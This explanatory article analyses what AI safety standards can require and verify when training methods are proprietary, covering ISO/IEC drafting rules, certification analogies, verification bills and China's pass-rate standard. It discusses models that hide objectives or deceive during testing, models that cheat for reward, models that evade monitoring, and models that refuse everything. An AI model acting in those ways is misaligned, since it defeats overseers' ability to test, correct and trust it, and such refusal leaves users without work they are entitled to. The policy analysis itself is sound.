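# What AI Safety Standards Can Require When Training Methods Stay Proprietary

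## What a safety standard can require and how compliance is checked

A safety standard is a published document that sets out what a product, or the organisation that makes it, must satisfy before anyone can claim that it conforms. Such standards exist for bicycle helmets and pressure vessels, and governments, standards bodies and AI companies are now writing them for artificial intelligence. But AI developers keep secret most of what they do to train their models, so an outsider checking a model against a standard may have little more than the finished model. Outsiders can still test for some safety requirements. Other requirements can only take the form of rules about how the developer works, and people who work on AI standards disagree about which requirements belong in each group.

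A standard is not binding on its own. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty that restrains members from using product rules to keep out imports, distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations. But a law or contract that refers to a standard turns its provisions into obligations.

### From a requirement to a certificate

*Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021) sets the rules for drafting standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is the ninth edition and appears to be current, since slides by the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026) on the 2026 edition of Part 1 still cite it.

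In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Drafters cannot use "must" for a requirement, because ISO and IEC reserve it for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature. ISO and IEC define a requirement as conveying "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", and anyone who deviates from it cannot claim conformance. Recommendations also belong to the normative part of a standard, but a company can ignore them and still conform. It can also ignore informative text, which only helps the reader to understand or use the document. A normative requirement is therefore a provision that a company must meet to claim conformity, usually with "shall" in it. Even a long AI standard may contain few of these.

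A requirement is of little use until somebody can check it. Conformity assessment is the general term for checking whether a requirement is met, and the WTO definition includes sampling, testing, inspection, accreditation and several other procedures. The strictest kind is a conformance test, which has a defined procedure and a pass mark. An audit of a company's records also counts, but it ends in an auditor's judgement more often than in a number.

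The American rule for bicycle helmets shows each step from requirement to certificate. It is a technical regulation, so compliance is compulsory, but it is built like a standard. The requirement takes one line in the Code of Federal Regulations, in which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2012) states that the peak acceleration of any impact "shall not exceed 300 g", or 300 times the acceleration of gravity. The test method takes much longer to describe. According to the CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets*, a guide for manufacturers, the tester straps the helmet to a headform containing an accelerometer and drops it down a rail or wire onto an anvil. The helmet has to hit a flat anvil at about 6.2 metres per second, which takes a fall of about two metres, and a hemispherical or curbstone-shaped anvil at 4.8 metres per second. Eight sample helmets undergo twenty impacts in total, some after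 being chilled or soaked, and a single reading above 300 g fails the model.

It took some work to make that number comparable between laboratories. When the CPSC (1998) issued the final rule, it reported a trial in which seven laboratories tested three helmet models to see whether rail rigs and wire rigs gave different results. They did not under the conditions that the rule allows, so the rule permits both. Each laboratory must also check its equipment by dropping an aluminium sphere onto a polyurethane pad three times. Each reading must be between 380 and 425 g, and all three must be within 20 g of each other. AI testing needs something similar, and *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that standards could require a confidence interval with every safety metric and could make laboratories report how much their results vary between runs and between hardware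 configurations.

The last step is the certificate. Under the helmet rule, it comes from the manufacturer or importer rather than an independent inspector. The firm puts a label inside the helmet, based on its own testing programme. The Snell Memorial Foundation, which runs its own helmet standard, wanted helmets to be cleared before sale. The CPSC preferred to rely on its powers to inspect firms, copy their records, take samples off the market and seek penalties of up to $1.5 million.

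### Three kinds of rule in one helmet

The 300 g limit is an outcome-based rule. It specifies the result the product must achieve but not the method, so a manufacturer can use whatever foam, shell and vents it likes.

The regulation also contains a design rule, which prescribes a particular technique, component or physical feature. Here, nothing on the inside surface of the helmet may project more than 2 millimetres. An inspector can check this with a ruler, but a manufacturer may not use a 3-millimetre projection even if it is safe.

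Process-based rules state what an organisation must do, plan, record or review. Each helmet manufacturer, for example, must run a "reasonable testing program" on samples from every production lot. It must keep the records for at least three years and provide them to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 48 hours of a request. If one helmet fails, the firm must investigate whether others in the lot would fail too. The CPSC lets each firm design its own programme and define the terms used in it, as long as the programme can reasonably establish whether the helmets comply.

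These process rules don't describe the helmet itself, so they depend on the outcome rule. The records they require are of drop tests or equivalent tests. Without the 300 g limit, those records would show only that the company had followed the record-keeping rules. This is the main worry about process rules for AI, because for some safety properties nobody has an equivalent of the drop test.

A rule that specifies an outcome can also work as a design rule. Barry Myers, a researcher at Duke University, recommended that the CPSC consider testing whether a sharp object could penetrate a helmet. The test specified an outcome, but Myers reasoned that it would force manufacturers to use hard shells, which he thought safer. The CPSC rejected the test because penetrating impacts were rare, no known study had found a statistically significant advantage for hard shells, and the extra cost, weight and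 discomfort might discourage riders from wearing helmets. Similarly, an AI test that only one training technique could pass would in effect be a design rule.

### Two drafting principles

ISO and IEC prefer outcome-based rules. Under the performance principle in clause 5.4 of their Directives, drafters must express requirements "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics" whenever possible. For example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a performance requirement would set criteria for the table's stability and strength. ISO and IEC say this approach leaves technical development as free as possible and avoids holding back innovative solutions. Drafters should also usually specify tests on the final product instead of requirements on the manufacturing process.

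Governments have accepted nearly the same principle in trade law. Article 2.8 of the WTO agreement commits members to specify technical regulations by performance "wherever appropriate", and an annex repeats the commitment for standards bodies that adopt its code of practice. Otherwise, a country could write a design rule around the product that its own manufacturers already make. But Article 2.8 constrains AI rules less than it may appear to, because "wherever appropriate" gives governments wide discretion and the agreement's definition of a technical regulation expressly covers production methods. The agreement also applies to goods and excludes services, so it is debatable whether it covers a model that customers reach only over the internet.

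Under ISO/IEC clause 5.5, however, "only those requirements that can be verified shall be included", which rules out subjective phrases like "sufficiently strong". Drafters may not specify a product's reliability or lifetime unless a known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had the same difficulty with warning labels on helmets. An earlier draft required labels likely to stay legible for the life of the helmet, and commenters objected that no laboratory could test for this. The CPSC knew of no test method either and changed the requirement to "durable" labels, although durability is hardly easier to test.

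The two principles agree for a helmet's impact test, because the drop test measures more or less the result that matters and anyone with a rig can run it. They conflict when the important result has no workable test. ISO and IEC seem to have faced this problem before. They concede in clause 5.4 of the Directives that performance testing can be complicated, costly and slow, and that some products, such as pressure vessels, require inspection of the manufacturing process itself. They don't explain why, but presumably a bad weld can pass the test and fail later.

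Clause 5.9 deals with complex items, for which an exhaustive list of performance requirements is impractical. The supplier can instead publish performance data, measured in a way that the standard specifies. ISO and IEC do not accept this option for health and safety requirements, so an AI safety standard could not use it for those requirements, however complex the model.

### Where AI safety strains both principles

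Tests of a model's behaviour can check many AI safety properties. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) sorts claims about a model by whether its observable behaviour can support them. Observing a model use a dangerous capability is enough to show that the model has it. Tests can also check whether a model stays within limits on bias, or on how far its performance drops under specified disturbances.

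Compliance is harder to check when a standard requires something to be absent. Suppose a standard included the requirement "the model shall have no hidden objectives", meaning goals that the model pursues without revealing them. A model with no such goal would behave well in the test, but so would a model that has one and conceals it during the test. Both would produce the same record, so an assessor could not use it to tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests, however well run, cannot establish the absence of hidden objectives or of deception.

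This position paper's core argument is logical, so it does not depend on any one experiment. The argument rules out proof, but a test that a deceptive model could pass only by being very capable and very consistent would still provide some evidence. Twenty drops do not prove that every helmet in the lot is sound either, but a helmet cannot perform better because it is being tested. Helmet regulators also have a short list of conditions to cover, while nobody has such a list for what people might type into a chatbot. Under the CPSC rule, a helmet fails if any permitted combination of anvil, impact site, impact order and conditioning makes it fail, so the Commission can look for the worst case.

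The line about hidden objectives follows the performance principle but breaks the verifiability principle. The drafter could replace it with "the developer shall document how it searched for hidden objectives". An assessor can check that, but it no longer requires anything of the model itself. The drafter could instead write a design rule that prescribes a training technique, but that would need good evidence that the technique works and someone with permission to look at the training.

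Legislators sometimes leave the problem unsolved. The European Union's AI Act calls for human overseers who can "correctly interpret" a system's output. This phrase is vague in the same way as "sufficiently strong" because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, the Act sets no threshold for a correct interpretation and names no method for verifying one.

Drafters can easily write process rules. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* lists many candidates, including tamper-evident logs of safety-relevant functions and technical documentation with sections on data governance, training and evaluation procedures, and the history of changes. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups governance structures, documentation and quality management as "controls" and treats them as one type of verification. An assessor can establish whether each of these exists, but cannot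 tell from the paperwork alone whether the model is any safer as a result.

### What developers keep secret, and from whom

A training method consists of the data, reward signals, training environments and procedures a developer uses to produce a model. The developer first trains the model to predict text from a very large collection, then trains it on examples of the desired behaviour. Next, the developer gives the model tasks, often in simulated workplaces or coding environments, and reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score is the reward signal. Choices at every stage affect safety. For example, a model rewarded for finishing tasks, regardless of how it finishes them, can learn to cheat.

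Developers have commercial and security reasons to keep their training methods secret. Finding a good method takes many expensive experiments that fail, and a competitor who could read the method would avoid that expense. Copying is also easier than in most industries, since a rival with enough computing power doesn't need a new factory. A full description could also help a hostile government or a criminal group build a comparable model without the safeguards, or show an attacker which situations the safety training never covered.

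"Proprietary" can mean different things, depending on who cannot see the method. In the mildest case, the method is hidden only from the public, and assessors can see it if they promise confidentiality. This is ordinary in other industries, so a trade secret is not by itself a reason to refuse an assessment. A shopper sees the label in the helmet, while the Commission's staff can read and copy the test records behind it. The WTO agreement assumes a similar arrangement for imported goods. Government assessors may ask only for the information they need to judge conformity and set their fees, and they must handle it in a way that protects legitimate commercial interests.

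At the next degree of secrecy, the developer also hides the method from assessors, even those willing to sign a confidentiality agreement. Seth and Sankarapu use a scale with five levels of access: observing the model's behaviour, reading documentation, partial access to the model's internals, full access to them, and access embedded in the state. They judge that independent verifiers under current law have only the first level. They considered bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test models under voluntary agreements with developers, but did not count one-off special arrangements.

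An assessor could have all of a model's numerical weights and still not know which data and rewards produced them. Access to the model's internals is still valuable. In one result that Seth and Sankarapu cite, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. Running these classifiers required weights and activations that outside verifiers do not ordinarily get.

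In the most severe case, the method is hidden from regulators too. Legal powers to see training information are meant to prevent this. Without them, compliance with a rule about training rests on the developer's word, and others can check only requirements whose effects are visible in the finished model. The same rule about training data can therefore be checked when secrecy is mildest but is close to an honour system when it is most severe.

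People who accept all of this still hold five views on what an AI safety standard should require. Some would test outcomes and leave developers free to choose their methods. Others would specify the developer's process, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for the management of AI. A third group would hold developers to their own frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A fourth group favours the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A fifth would give assessors confidential access to information the public cannot see. The choice depends largely on four disputed questions of fact: how much passing a test reveals about rare failures, whether behaviour in a test carries over to actual use, how outcome-based and process-based rules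 have worked in other industries, and whether a developer can prove a claim about its training without revealing the method.

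## The case for testing outcomes and leaving methods free

People who favour outcome-based rules point out that a standard usually takes years to write, while AI developers change their training methods every few months. In 2023 a drafter might reasonably have required reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers now use many other methods too, and an assessor enforcing that rule would learn little about how safe a model is. A limit on what the finished model does would last longer, although somebody would still have to update the tests.

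An outcome rule also works when the training method is secret, because the assessor needs access only to the finished model. Developers can compete on how to comply. If one of them finds a cheaper way to stop a model from helping with bioweapons, it can adopt the method without persuading a committee of its rivals to amend the standard. And the public mostly cares about whether a model harms people, rather than whether its developer held the required review meetings.

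Interoperability standards, which let products from different companies work together, are probably the best evidence for testing outcomes and leaving methods free. Engineers have taken this approach to them for decades.

### What interoperability standards leave out

Digital video is too bulky to send as is, so an encoder compresses it into a stream of bits, and a decoder in the television or phone turns the bits back into pictures. The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), which writes video standards for ISO and IEC, specifies the format of the bitstream and what the decoder must do with it, but lets each firm design its own encoder.

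In the H.264 video standard of 2003, for example, the encoder cuts each picture into blocks. For each block, it can find a similar patch in a picture it has already sent, then send how far the patch has moved and the remaining difference, rounded to save bits. The standard specifies how to write down the movement and the difference, and exactly which pixels a decoder must produce from them. It doesn't specify how to search for the patch or how coarsely to round, though much of the skill in encoding is in making those choices.

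This makes testing fairly simple. The standards bodies publish sample bitstreams with the correct pictures, and a decoder has to match them exactly. To check an encoder, a tester can feed its output to a reference decoder and look for violations of the format, without seeing the encoder's code. Firms kept improving their encoders long after MPEG had finished the standard, and the improvements reached televisions that people already owned. In 2015 Netflix began choosing encoding settings for each title, since a simple cartoon needs far fewer bits than an action film. It could do this without a committee's approval or new decoders for its customers.

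The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the main technical standards of the internet, likewise concentrates on what machines send each other. It also tests the standards themselves. Under RFC 2026, its 1996 process rules, a specification could usually enter the standards track before anyone had built it. To reach the next level, it needed at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, that worked together. This applied to every option and feature, so the working group had to drop any that only one team had got working. Most specifications never left the first level, and in 2011 RFC 6410 reduced the three levels to two. The top level still requires two independent implementations that work together, and now also requires widespread deployment.

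If two teams that share only a standard's text can build things that work together, the text probably doesn't rely on knowledge held inside one company. AI standards could similarly require that two laboratories, given only the written description of a safety test, reach the same verdict on the same model.

Wi-Fi adds a certificate to a technical standard. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers writes the radio standard, 802.11, but early products built to it didn't always connect to each other. In 1999 a group of companies founded what is now the Wi-Fi Alliance to solve this. To certify a new router, a company joins the Alliance, picks the certification programmes that match the router's features and sends samples to an authorised laboratory. The laboratory checks that the router can connect to a test bed of devices from several manufacturers, set up an encrypted link and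 carry data fast enough. If the router fails, the company fixes it and tries again. If it passes, the Alliance lists it in a public database and lets the company use the "Wi-Fi Certified" logo. The company can later certify a closely related model without repeating all the tests. The laboratory doesn't have to read the router's firmware or find out how its chip prioritises devices.

### Regulatory markets

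Most AI risks have no test bed like this, so someone would have to invent the tests. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose creating a market for them. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, a company that such a scheme would regulate. Their earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), already contained the basic design.

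Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn goals into detailed requirements for AI. Industry has the skill, but if it writes the standards, private engineers end up making choices about values that voters should control. They propose that the government set the required outcomes and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but they could choose which one and switch.

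With self-driving cars, for instance, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator could require access to the cars' data and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it causes a crash. The government would track accidents among the cars each regulator oversees, and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator with bad results. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because all of them would have to reach the same outcome.

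An AI developer might not get the freedom that MPEG gives an encoder designer, because the government leaves the method to the private regulator, which can then prescribe a technique to the company. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different demographic groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's outputs, and one has panels of people judge test cases, like juries. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A company that wanted to keep its training data secret could choose a regulator that tests outputs, but only where the government had licensed one.

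Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models, the most capable ones, concerns biological weapons. Private regulators would red-team a model, which means having testers attack it to make it misbehave. To get a licence, a regulator would need testing that warrants "high confidence" that non-state actors could not use the model to improve their ability to produce bioterror toxins, even with state-of-the-art attacks. A government expert group would decide what counts as high confidence. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, that phrase would be no more acceptable than "sufficiently strong". Hadfield and Clark expect more precise requirements, perhaps metrics, to follow with experience. Until then, applying the outcome rule would mean government experts judging the private regulators' testing methods.

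Private regulators also depend on AI companies for business. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulators might help the companies cheat to win that business, and that a field with only two or three developers may be too small for real competition. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to study how governments should reward private regulators. It finds that paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour is a poor incentive, because AI companies adjust to how hard the regulators look and the regulators then have little reason to improve. It works better to pay them by default and withhold the reward when they miss something they should have caught. The model assumes that the government can force every AI company to use at least one regulator.

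### The verification bills

American legislators have put parts of this idea into bills for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI. When California's SB 813 began in 2025, it offered legal protection to developers who got their models certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described an early version of this protection as "civil immunity". Under another early version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill stalled that year and that Fathom, the group backing it, planned to try again.

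Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set the criteria for designating verifiers, who will propose their own benchmarks and methods. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire a verifier and drops the presumption of reasonable care. A court can treat an audit as relevant to a lawsuit, but not as conclusive.

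The law also sets no outcome for a model to reach. It defines a covered audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 813*, shows that the definition in a mid-2026 draft also included assessing a model against "an advanced safety standard". The bill once looked rather like a regulatory market, but it has become a voluntary scheme, mostly for checking processes.

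Other states have also been cautious. Connecticut passed a voluntary pilot, which BABL AI expects to begin on 1 July 2027. Under a Virginia bill, a state agency would have licensed verifiers, but the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only ordered a study of the idea, due by 1 November 2026.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, is the bill closest to Hadfield and Clark's design. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. The required outcome is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe under the bill is an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through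 a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Each applicant for a verifier's licence would propose its own tests and metrics. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved failed to reach the outcome, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer had not fixed it. This is close to the incentive *Both eyes open* recommends. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and so leaves room for better methods. OpenAI also supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But the bill is still far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to House committees on 23 July 2026, and it doesn't appear to have moved since.

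Even this bill relies on verifiers assessing the developer's governance, risk monitoring and safety framework, rather than on tests of the finished model. The verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The fines in the bill's verification section are for failures such as not hiring a verifier, refusing it access or not filing reports, not for missing the outcome, although the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The drafters presumably saw that nobody can tell from a model's test scores whether "benefits outweigh catastrophic risk".

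The California law and the federal bill both let verifiers take money from the companies they assess. California forbids payment that depends on the result, but a company can still choose a more lenient verifier next time. Thorough work is also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, to investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paid for the tokens. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

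### Where the analogy with interoperability fails

MPEG can leave encoders free partly because it requires only that they produce a valid bitstream. An encoder could meet that requirement even if it turned every film into a plain grey image. MPEG leaves picture quality to customers because they can see it for themselves. In AI safety, the equivalent of picture quality is what needs regulating, and customers often can't see it.

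Interoperability failures are also frequent and obvious. If a new router doesn't connect, its owner knows within minutes and returns it, so manufacturers soon learn about faults that laboratory tests missed. By contrast, a model that gives real help with making a pathogen in one conversation out of a hundred million could easily pass a test of a few thousand conversations. The harm might come months later, with nothing to link it to the model.

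Wi-Fi certification did much worse at testing security, which an attacker wants to break, than at testing connections, which the makers of both devices want to work. In 2004 the Alliance began certifying products for WPA2, which encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker within radio range could replay one message from the exchange in which two devices set up their encryption key. The victim's device would then reinstall the same key and reset a counter that should never repeat, which could let the attacker decrypt its traffic. The flaw was in the protocol, so even products that implemented it correctly were vulnerable. The certification tests had missed the flaw for thirteen years because they paired devices that both followed the rules. The Alliance then added a test for this attack. AI developers face the same problem with people who try to get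 around a model's safeguards with prompts.

Systems can also interoperate and still harm third parties. In October 1986, computers on the early internet were exchanging correctly formatted messages, but they kept resending lost data into links that were already full. Traffic between two sites in Berkeley, a few hundred metres apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson, a researcher at one of the sites, worked out how senders should slow down. Although the IETF normally avoids design rules, it made his algorithm compulsory in 1989, in RFC 1122. A sender that ignored congestion might have served its owner well enough while slowing everyone else down. The IETF later accepted other algorithms, once engineers had a better idea of how to judge them. Similarly, a temporary design rule might be reasonable for some AI risks until somebody knows how to test for the result.

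Finally, people have to agree on what the outcome should be. Hadfield and Clark point out that the early standards bodies dealt with products such as screw threads and steel rails, and that even their safety work had uncontroversial aims, such as keeping riverboat boilers from exploding. People disagree about what makes a hiring system fair. ISO and IEC have published a report with statistical measures of bias, but courts decide discrimination cases by weighing evidence and precedent, and no single number replaces that. Hadfield and Clark would therefore have governments choose the outcome, but somebody would still have to find a way to measure it.

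### Liability and monitoring after release

Supporters of outcome rules can reply that liability would supplement the test before release. A developer that has to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to look for failures that the official test misses, and it can use knowledge of its training that it would never show to an assessor. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, so a court may not need to examine the training method. In a negligence case, the injured person's lawyers would probably ask for the training records.

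This works less well for the worst harms. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer is able to pay. When a criminal misuses a model, it may also be hard to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without it. Some of these bills also reduce liability. An early version of SB 813 would have protected certified developers. The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Hadfield and Clark note that credit rating agencies had similar protection before the 2008 financial crisis, with no formal government oversight. The FRONTIER Act would at least subject verifiers to oversight, but they would have little to lose except their licence.

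Monitoring after release looks more promising, because it can detect near misses as well as disasters. Near misses should be more common, so regulators could learn from them sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include theft of a model's weights and cases outside of tests where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A verifier would have seven days to report that one of its earlier findings no longer held, and the government could order an extra assessment at any time.

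An outcome rule with monitoring suits harms that a regulator can count without much help from the manufacturer, such as car crashes. But if a model evades monitoring inside the company that built it, the developer may be the only one who could notice. The regulator would then need process rules to make sure the developer keeps logs, reviews them and reports what it finds.

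## AI safety requirements already written as tests with pass marks

Several governments and organisations have already written AI safety requirements as tests. A Chinese national standard sets percentages for how often a model must answer safely and how clean its training data must be. Most of the other tests have a method but no pass mark, so someone else would have to set one.

### China's question banks and pass rates

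*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set numerical limits for providers of chatbots and similar services. A national standard built on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as voluntary, but services that could sway public opinion must file with the authorities, and the drafters wrote the standard partly to support that process.

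Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", starting with incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover violations of people's rights, commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. A government with different values could use the same method with a different list of risks.

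The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. A tester draws at least 1,000 at random and puts them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the risks, both when people mark them and when software does. The test uses the model's raw output, so a provider can't pass by adding a filter that blocks bad answers before they reach the user.

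A model that refused every question would pass this test. The provider therefore needs two more banks of 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoids politics altogether would fail.

| What the tester samples | Minimum sample | Threshold | Place in the 2025 standard |
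|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Main text |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix B |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix B |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | Main text; sample size in Appendix B |
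| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | Appendix B |

The first three rows set numerical rules for an input to training. They work like design rules, because a developer that found another way to get safe answers would still have to meet them. Nobody can check them from the finished model. To check the 5 per cent limit under Appendix B, the assessor reads at least a tenth of the provider's own sampling records to see whether the provider rejected the bad sources. For the filtered data, the assessor samples the data directly. Both methods assume that the training data is secret from the public but not from the assessor.

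The 2024 document allowed providers to assess themselves if their legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance signed. These providers could also write their own questions, so two models could both score 92 per cent on tests of very different difficulty. Helmet laboratories check their rigs against a standard aluminium sphere, but the Chinese documents have no equivalent shared set of questions.

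The 90 per cent threshold also applies to the combined score across all the risks, whereas a helmet fails on a single reading above 300 g. If a bank of 2,000 questions contained the minimum of 50 about promoting terrorism, a model that failed all 50 and nothing else would score about 97.5 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The newer standard is looser in one respect. In 2024 all of these pass rates were "shall" requirements, although most of the bank sizes were only recommendations. GB/T 45654 keeps two of the thresholds in the main text and moves the rest, along with the question banks, to an appendix marked "for reference". A provider must therefore reach 90 per cent but can formally choose its own questions, though the authorities may well expect it to follow the appendix. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thinks it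 is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

The 2024 document also told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to models that could help make malware or biological weapons. It set no threshold for any of these, and the list of 31 risks doesn't name them.

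### Grades relative to other models

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, privacy, and bad medical or legal advice. MLCommons keeps the test questions hidden from developers.

The tester sends the chatbot prompts written to draw out harmful responses and records its replies. Several language models fine-tuned for the task then judge whether each reply violates a written standard. People rate a small percentage of the replies to check the models' judgments. Developers get a separate set of practice prompts. The tester doesn't need the chatbot's weights or any information about how the developer trained it.

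MLCommons turns the share of violating responses into one of five grades. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold, of less than 0.1 per cent. The others depend on a reference system that MLCommons derived from openly available models. A chatbot is Very Good if it has fewer than half as many violations as the reference, Good if it has between half and one and a half times as many, Fair up to three times, and Poor beyond that. If the reference violated the standard in 2 per cent of its responses, a chatbot with the same rate would be Good. If MLCommons later adopted a reference with a rate of 1 per cent, the same chatbot would be Fair.

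A relative scale lets the standard rise as models improve, without a new debate over the thresholds each time. But "Good" means only that a chatbot is about as safe as some others, so it could still be unsafe if they are. MLCommons also doesn't say which grade is a pass. A law or a purchasing contract could set a passing grade, but it would also have to specify which version of the reference to use.

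Version 1.0 of the test covers only American English text and exchanges of one prompt and one response, so it misses a user who works towards a dangerous request over twenty messages. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

### Test methods that leave the number to others

ISO and IEC have published several documents on testing AI, and these mostly specify the method. TS 4213, from 2022, covers classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. It deals with keeping test data separate from training data, choosing a performance measure, and checking whether a difference between two models is due to more than chance.

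The choice of measure can determine which filters pass a test. Suppose a filter reads 1,000 messages, of which 10 are dangerous, and flags 8 of the dangerous ones along with 50 harmless ones. Its accuracy, the share of messages it sorts correctly, is 94.8 per cent. A filter that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. Recall, the share of dangerous messages that a filter catches, is 80 per cent for the first filter and zero for the second. A requirement for "95 per cent accuracy" would therefore fail the useful filter and pass one that catches nothing. TS 4213 can help a drafter avoid this mistake, but the drafter still has to decide how much recall to require.

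The 24029 series deals with robustness, meaning whether a neural network keeps working when its input changes. Part 1 is a technical report surveying the available methods, so it contains no requirements. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, in which software tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a range. For example, it might prove that a network still reads a particular photograph of a stop sign correctly after any brightness change of up to 5 per cent. The user of the standard chooses the range. Such a proof normally requires the network's weights. It is much harder for a large language model, partly because nobody has a good definition of a 5 per cent change to a sentence.

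The 42119 series adapts general software testing standards to AI. It helps testers plan around a system's risks and choose suitable techniques, and ISO and IEC have also been working on a part about red teaming. But a tester who follows a red-teaming method still needs a limit on how many attacks can succeed before the system fails the test.

Standards committees have a decent reason to leave the pass mark open, since they write for every use of AI at once, and an error rate that is fine for a spam filter could be terrible for a tumour detector. A regulator can take a committee's test method and set a pass mark for one use, but so far few have done so.

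Government testing institutes have also started with testing methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union has finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, how to keep settings and scoring comparable, and how to draw out a model's best performance. Drawing out best performance matters when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a tester who gives up too early may wrongly conclude that a model lacks one.

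Members of the network have written separately about two choices behind the Chinese standard and AILuminate, namely what to test and how much of the test to publish. Singapore's institute discusses how to test the whole system people use, including its tools and filters, whereas China's 90 per cent threshold applies to the model alone. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but may withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons. Keeping questions secret also makes them harder to train on, but it gives a developer that fails less information for checking the result.

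### Testing a model against its developer's own description

Many developers now publish a description of how their models should behave, which gives outsiders something to test against. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators such a description. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the description must cover the model's principles, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing text the model receives before a conversation). But *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have little independent guidance on how to write these documents.

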